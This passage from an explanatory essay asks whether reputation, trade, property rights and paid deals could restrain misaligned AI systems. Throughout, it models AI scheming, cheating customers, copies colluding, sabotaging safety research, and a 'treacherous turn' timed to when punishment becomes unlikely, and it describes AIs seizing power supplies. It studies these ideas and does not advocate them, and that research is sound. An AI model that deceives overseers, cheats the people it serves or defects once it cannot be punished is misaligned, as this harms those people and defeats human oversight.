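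This calculation leaves out the discount factor, d. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if every exchange is worth 3, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI would then have to value next year's trade at about 80 percent of this year's if it traded once a day, and at about 99 percent if it traded once a month. An AI that expected to be retired within the year would do better to attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, and the AI could be less patient if the gains from trade grew over time, but the argument still depends on the AI having a long future.

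The restraint also depends on neither side knowing when the dealings will end. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised this problem in the episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He suggested that because AI systems are easier to improve than people, both sides might foresee a day when the AIs could take what they wanted. Humans would then have a reason to strike first, and the AIs would have a reason to strike before that. Salib agreed that if both sides could predict a near date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now.

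He thinks that date may be further off than people expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour, but if he charges $300, hiring him still saves her $200. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers while it did something more valuable.

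Whether an AI would choose to trade with people depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of specialised AI chips could gain by hiring people, because they don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve. Even if an AI did hire people, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it would pay them enough to live on.

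Filan asked why reputation could not support this trade without contracts. Salib replied that reputation matters a lot in ordinary business but builds on the law. If a developer may legally empty its AI's bank account, the AI has little reason to earn anything. He thought reputation without law works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The historical cases support him, since even the diamond dealers had courts to fall back on.

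### One law for people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson made a related case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property, and the values those neighbours would report in a survey matter much less. Robots would need a law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their savings.

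This argument has an advantage over Salib and Goldstein's. The law could protect even people who have nothing left to sell, because the robots would uphold it for the sake of their dealings with each other.

But they might not extend it to people. The New York diamond dealers had strict rules for trading among themselves, but these did little to protect couples buying engagement rings. Hanson's later essay *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that people and robots live intermingled and share the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. That would make it harder for robots to exclude people from legal protection. People would have to arrange this while they still had the influence to do so.

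A reader of Hanson's first essay objected that people fear a single AI seizing power. A single ruler would have no equals, so it would not need law to keep the peace with them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when a powerful AI would gain by robbing people. At first glance, it would gain if the property's value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. If a factory site was worth $10 million to an AI and the human owner's output was worth $2 million, the law would protect the owner only if it made seizure cost the AI more than $8 million. The essay describes a partial move towards Hanson's view from an earlier expectation that law would fail once AI became far more powerful than people.

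### Deals with an AI that expects to be replaced

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers schemers, which are AIs that hide their real aims and behave well because people are watching. It focuses on schemers that are too weak to take over, with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and that expect a more capable model to replace them soon. A developer could pay such an AI to reveal its aims, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research.

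The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

An AI that expects to be replaced is willing to make a deal because it is unlikely to gain power itself and its successor may not share its goals. Even a modest payment could be better than its alternatives. Money that outlasts the AI also gives it something to lose in its last period, provided it cares what happens after it is gone.

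An AI also has to believe that it will be paid, which Redwood Research regards as the main obstacle. A retired AI cannot complain, so the developer's main selfish reason to pay would be to build a reputation with later AIs. But Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are badly placed to judge what is true because people control so much of what they see. A later AI would have trouble checking whether its developer had kept earlier promises.

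*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that the parties can verifiably complete soon over deals that rest on long-term promises. An AI could trust such short-term deals more easily, but people would have to judge its conduct with the tools they have now.

There is little evidence yet that payment changes what models do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models.

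Payment could also encourage scheming. An AI that learned of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of its own past scheming might scheme and keep the evidence to sell. Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave the AI worse off even if the developer paid, because the developer might then modify it or decide not to release it.

### Who bears the loss

When customers leave a dishonest company, its owners lose future profits. If an AI system cheats, the loss could fall on the copy that cheated, the model, its successors or the developer, and a loss to one may not matter to the others.

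A copy of a chat model may run for only one conversation. If it cares only about its own dealings, penalties after that conversation won't deter it from cheating. The model itself, the trained program that every copy runs, lasts until the developer retires it. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that property rights make sense for AIs whose desires persist across contexts, but not for current models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The same is true of reputation, which can restrain an AI only if the AI cares about the later dealings in which it would be penalized for cheating.

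It is also unclear whether a promise by one copy would bind the others. Redwood Research suggests giving later copies a summary of the deal, or training the model on documents about it.

For a model with goals of its own, a scheduled retirement date is a known last period. Suppose the model earns 10 a month from honest trade, can gain 60 by cheating once, and discounts the future only for the chance of retirement. If it knows the date, it will cheat when five or fewer months of trade remain, since they are worth at most 50. If it faces a one in ten chance of retirement every month, the discount factor d is 0.9 and its future trade is always worth 90, which is more than it could gain by cheating. Keeping the date uncertain would therefore help deter cheating, though a model might guess the date from how often its developer has released new models.

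The model might also stay honest for its successor's sake. A business owner close to retirement can sell a good name, but an AI model can't, because the developer owns the name and passes it to the next model. In the model's last month, an honest name is worth 90 to its successor, so the model would give up a gain of 60 to stay honest only if it valued the successor's profits at least two-thirds as much as its own. Redwood Research doubts that misaligned models will usually share their successors' goals. Shared goals could also be dangerous, because a model might help its successor take over.

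The developer loses money when its customers leave, so it has the usual commercial reason to prevent cheating, whatever the model's goals are. It can monitor the model, retrain it or withdraw it. Reputation then restrains the company, which has to control its AI by other means. If its monitoring fails, the developer still has a reason to prevent cheating but cannot detect it.

### Many copies under one name

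Thousands of copies of a model may trade under the same name, so customers who catch one copy cheating have reason to distrust them all. Suppose 100 copies each have the same payoffs as the firm in the earlier example: an honest profit of 10 a period, a gain of 60 from cheating once, and a discount factor of 0.9. If one copy cheats and customers find out, it gains 60, but the copies together lose future profits worth 100 × 90, or 9,000.

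A shared name can therefore prevent cheating that a single firm would find worthwhile. If half of all cheating is detected, a single firm expects to lose 45 by cheating and still cheats. The 100 copies together expect to lose 4,500 if one of them cheats, so they have good reason to prevent it.

But if all 100 copies cheat at once, they gain 6,000. They would lose more than that if exposure were certain, but if the chance of exposure is one half, the expected loss is still 4,500, so cheating pays. The copies are then in the same position as the single firm. At that chance of exposure, cheating pays whenever more than 75 of them take part.

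Cheating might be easier to detect if many copies did it together. If each fraud had an independent 2 percent chance of coming to light, customers would have an 87 percent chance of discovering at least one of 100. The expected loss would then be about 7,800, and the copies would do better to stay honest. However, copies of one model are likely to use the same methods, so if one fraud escapes detection, the others may too.

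A copy acting alone will also refrain from cheating only if it counts the other copies' losses as its own. If it cares only about its own profits, it expects to lose 45 and cheats, just as an employee may take a bonus for a fraud that ruins the company. Concern for each other makes copies less likely to cheat alone, but it also makes it easier for them to cheat as a group. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce partly because many copies that could easily coordinate might no longer have reason to keep the peace.

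### When a good reputation raises the temptation

An AI agent can now take payments and collect ratings on a blockchain, a shared public record, under a name that need not be tied to any person or company. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model such an agent in *Tempting the Agent*. A higher rating and a longer track record bring it more business. It can earn a fee on that business, or steal part of the money customers entrust to it and carry on with a damaged reputation or a new one.

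A good reputation therefore increases both what the agent can earn and what it can steal. If ratings change slowly and the agent pays no deposit, its temptation grows with its reputation whenever

share it can steal > fee / (1 − d).

In the main numerical example, the fee is 6 percent and the agent can steal 70 percent. If d is 0.9, a fee of 6 cents per dollar of business every period is worth 60 cents today, less than the 70 cents the agent could steal.

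Suppose that starting again costs $20 and that we ignore what the agent would earn afterwards. An agent with $100 of business can make $60 by staying honest or $50 by stealing, so it stays honest. If its reputation grows until it handles $1,000 of business, it can make $600 by staying honest or $680 by stealing, so customers' greater trust has given it a reason to steal from them. If d is 0.95, each dollar of business brings in fees worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable instead.

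Customers who see only an excellent record cannot tell which case applies. They can protect themselves by limiting how much of their money the agent holds at any time.

Gatta and colleagues also compare two consequences of cheating. In one, the cheat keeps its name and the credit for its long record, but its rating falls. In the other, it has to start again with almost no record. Starting again generally deters cheating better, because none of the old reputation survives. As with Friedman and Resnick's "cheap pseudonyms", this works only if newcomers struggle to win customers. A rating system that averages one large theft with thousands of good reviews lets the thief keep much of its reputation, even though its name never changes.

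A deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating generally reduces the range of reputations at which cheating pays. Suppose the agent must deposit 20 cents for each dollar of business, and tying up money costs it 3 percent a period. Theft now brings 50 cents per dollar instead of 70, because the agent loses the deposit. Honest profit falls from 6 cents a period to 5.4, and that stream of profit is worth 54 cents, so a better reputation no longer makes theft more attractive.

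The drawback is that honest agents make less effort, because each dollar of future business that effort brings in is now worth less to them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. In their model, if tying up money is costly enough, a larger deposit can even tempt an agent with a lot of business more strongly to cheat, although it doesn't lead agents to cheat where they would otherwise have been honest.

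### Exposure, withdrawal and outsiders

AI systems may be easier to hold to account than companies in one respect, because a developer can record everything a model writes and keep the model itself for later study. Redwood Research expects future tools to show what an old model was trying to do, so a fraud that nobody can detect today might be discovered years later. Salib and Goldstein would require AIs to log how they use computing power and to share copies of themselves with regulators. These measures raise the chance of exposure, but late exposure deters only an AI that cares about the distant future.

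For reputation to restrain a seller, customers must also be able to leave. The Pentagon kept buying from large contractors that had cheated it, probably in part because it could not replace them. A company that has replaced staff with an AI may be similarly stuck with it. AI customers may not leave even when they can. In the simulated expert market, GPT-5.1 buyers kept going back to sellers that had cheated them.

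Reputation would give the least protection to people who had nothing an AI wanted to buy. In Salib and Goldstein's game, "humans" are a single player, so an AI that harms anyone loses its trade with everyone. A real AI might need to trade only with the people who run its computers and power stations. It could treat them honestly for decades while harming others, much as a company can pollute and still keep its customers.

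The law would have to protect people whom reputation does not, and Salib and Goldstein think property rights would also help with this, because a court can fine an AI that owns something. They would base the fine on how much the offence helped the AI gain power, since an AI could quietly buy weapons or political influence long before it harmed anyone. But fines would work only while the authorities were strong enough to collect them.

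### When nobody can punish the AI

The same is true of reputation. Suppose the AI's partners are certain to discover its misconduct, but can still punish it at that point only with probability q. In the running example, the expected loss falls from 90 to 90q. The AI does at least as well by being honest if 90q is at least 60, so q must be at least two-thirds.

An AI that cared only about its payoff would behave the same at a q of 1 and a q of 0.7. People could watch it deal honestly for years while their power to punish it declined, and they would see no warning in its record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such an AI's change in behaviour a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves those goals, and it stops when it is strong enough not to need human cooperation.

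Good behaviour would not even show that q was still above two-thirds. Suppose q is 0.6 now and will be zero next period. Cheating once now would gain 6 on average, while cheating once next period would gain 54 in today's terms, so a patient AI would wait until then to cheat.

Growing power could also raise the gain from cheating. If an AI could take 100 instead of 60, it would cheat even if punishment were certain, because the trade it would lose is worth only 90.

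One reply to Bostrom is that power may shift gradually. If many AI systems gain power at different speeds, some may overestimate their chances and cheat too early. An AI that puts q at 0.6 when it is really 0.8 will probably be punished, and people will learn something about similar systems. Salib and Goldstein expect that a failed attempt to seize power would unite people against AIs, whatever legal rights AIs had. But more capable AIs are less likely to overestimate their chances, and people might dismiss a minor incident.

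Gradual change would also give people time to keep q high. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system for shutting down dangerous AIs could deter an attack without being perfectly reliable. In the running example, it would only need to work two times out of three.

Even an AI that was sure to win a war might prefer peace if fighting destroyed some of what it wanted. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 percent and should accept any peaceful deal that offers more. If the AI were certain to win, it would expect 80 percent, so a deal would still be possible but would leave people with less than 20 percent. An AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses would not have this reason for peace either.

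Other AIs might also punish a cheat after people had lost the power to do so. If an AI robbed its human customers, other AIs might stop trusting it with their money, but only if they saw the robbery as a sign of how it would treat them. They might instead see people as outsiders and overlook the robbery, much as investors barely react when a bank breaks rules that protect people who are not its customers. They might even join in, as the vending agents did when they fixed prices.

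The remaining reply is to give AIs values that do not depend on reputation. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law for its own sake. Such a system would stay honest at any q. But while people can still punish cheating, a selfish AI has reason to behave the same way. If people reward AIs that seem sincere, a selfish AI has even more reason to imitate sincere ones, like the calculating player who copies tit for tat until near the end of the game. Good conduct under supervision is therefore weak evidence that the training has worked, and developers need a way to examine an AI's motives directly.
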